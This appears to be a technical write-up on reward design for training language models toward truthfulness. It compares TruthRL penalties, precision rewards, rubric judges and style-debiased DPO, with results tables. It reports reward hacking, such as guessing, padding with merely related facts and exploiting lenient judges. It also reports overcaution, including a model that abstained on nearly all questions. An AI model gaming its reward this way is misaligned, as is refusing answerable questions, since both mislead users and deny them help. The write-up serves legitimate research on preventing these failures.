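*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical rewards instead of a ranking. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention such as "I don't know" earns 0, and a false answer earns −1. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer only when p is above one half. If abstaining earns a instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + a)/2.

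The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B behaved after training with different values of a. The test used short factual questions with retrieved documents. Before training, the model gave 49% correct and 44% false answers.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
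| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training on the three-step rubric's verdicts gives the same threshold for guessing as TruthRL. A right answer beats an abstention on truthfulness, while a wrong answer ties with it at 0 and then loses on untruthful content. A guess therefore beats an abstention with probability p, the chance that the guess is right, so guessing has the higher expected reward when p is above one half. This also holds when the reward is a win rate within a group, as long as a tie counts as half a win.

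If the developer uses the score S = 25T + 5C + H as the reward, the model can learn to guess when it should refuse. A perfect answer scores 124, a polite refusal 21 and a completely wrong answer 0, so guessing raises the expected reward whenever the model has more than about a 17% chance of being right. The score ranks individual answers correctly, but reinforcement learning maximises the average score, and the large weight on truthfulness means that even unlikely guesses can raise it. Adding the veto for dangerous claims raises the threshold to 59% when a wrong answer would be dangerous.

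A fixed penalty for false answers is also easier to adjust. If the penalty is 3 instead of 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct, which might suit medical questions. With verdicts from the ranked rubric, that threshold stays at 50% however harmful a mistake would be.

Grading a whole answer for truthfulness and scoring each claim separately differ most on long answers. Suppose a model can add five speculative claims, each with a 30% chance of being a main point the answer lacks and otherwise false. At least one will be right 83% of the time. If one more main point is enough to raise the truthfulness grade, the longer answer usually wins, even though 3.5 of the five additions are false on average. If each true claim gained 1 point and each false claim lost 1, the additions would lose 2 points on average. Requiring several more main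 points for a higher grade would make this guessing less likely to succeed. TruthRL's experiments covered short answers with a known correct reply, so this comparison is only a calculation.

A penalty does not prevent every kind of overcaution. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL cut Qwen2.5-7B's false answers from 61% to 13% across four benchmarks, but correct answers also fell from 23% to 19%. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule, the trained Llama model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference, so almost any attempt was likely to be penalized. A judge that too often labels true claims false could have the same effect.

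### Thin answers, padding and guesses

Training a model on the verdicts of a judge that weighs untruthful content first should produce refusals and thin answers. Rewards based on *precision*, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, create a similar incentive. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate its own most precise answers. The answers became thinner, with supported claims falling from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. They then tried several rewards in reinforcement learning, using VeriScore to check claims and GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with the original model's.

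| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and a pairwise verdict on overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding the number of supported claims prevented thin answers but encouraged padding. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the pairwise verdict to the reward largely fixed this, although a win added only 0.1, enough to offset a loss of about 10 points of precision.

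Under the three-step rubric, facts about immigration law should earn no credit, provided the judge can tell relevant facts from merely related ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with a list of criteria. They checked the training judge against a panel of three frontier models from different companies. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as crediting a point that an answer met only in part, merely implied, or replaced with something on the same topic.

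Even with the stronger judge, the trained medical model did better only when it was evaluated with the rubrics. Judges using them preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges from the same panel without them preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults. This imbalance may explain the declines, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the weights would help.

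This is the nearest measured evidence for the main risk of putting truthfulness first. That criterion also rewards what an answer contains, so a model can gain an extra truthfulness grade while adding several false claims. No study seems to have trained a model on verdicts from this exact order. A developer who does should track the win rate, the number of false claims per answer, and how often the model refuses questions it used to answer correctly.

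### Teaching facts instead of style

Winning and losing answers often differ in style as well as in facts, and a model trained with DPO learns both differences. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found an extreme case when they taught models new facts using a correct reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. In about two thirds of the pairs from one collection, the model's answer was also factually correct. Training on such pairs with ordinary DPO taught the model to avoid correct answers because of their wording.

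Their remedy has a judge score how far the two answers agree on the facts, from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.5, the pair keeps its original winner. Otherwise, the method swaps winner and loser and multiplies the pair's weight by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. With 100 such pairs and 200 that differ only in style, the method halves the weight of each swapped pair. The 200 swapped pairs then move the model away from the reference style as much as the other 100 move it towards that style, so the effects of style cancel and the effect of the factual differences remains. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

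On questions about long stories, accuracy was 56.2% before this stage. It reached at most 56.5% with ordinary DPO, and 59.2% with the new method. On facts that change over time, ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while the new method raised it to 98.2%. The second result comes from a single training run, and a language model graded the answers.

The method needs a correct reference for each question, but a developer using the ranked rubric can still use part of the idea by recording which criterion decided each pair. The model learns facts from the pairs decided by truthfulness or untruthful content. If helpfulness decides most of the pairs, the model will mainly learn style, even though helpfulness comes last in the rubric. The judge's TIE verdicts may also be worth keeping, because *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports earlier work in which training on ties made DPO rely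 less on features unrelated to quality.
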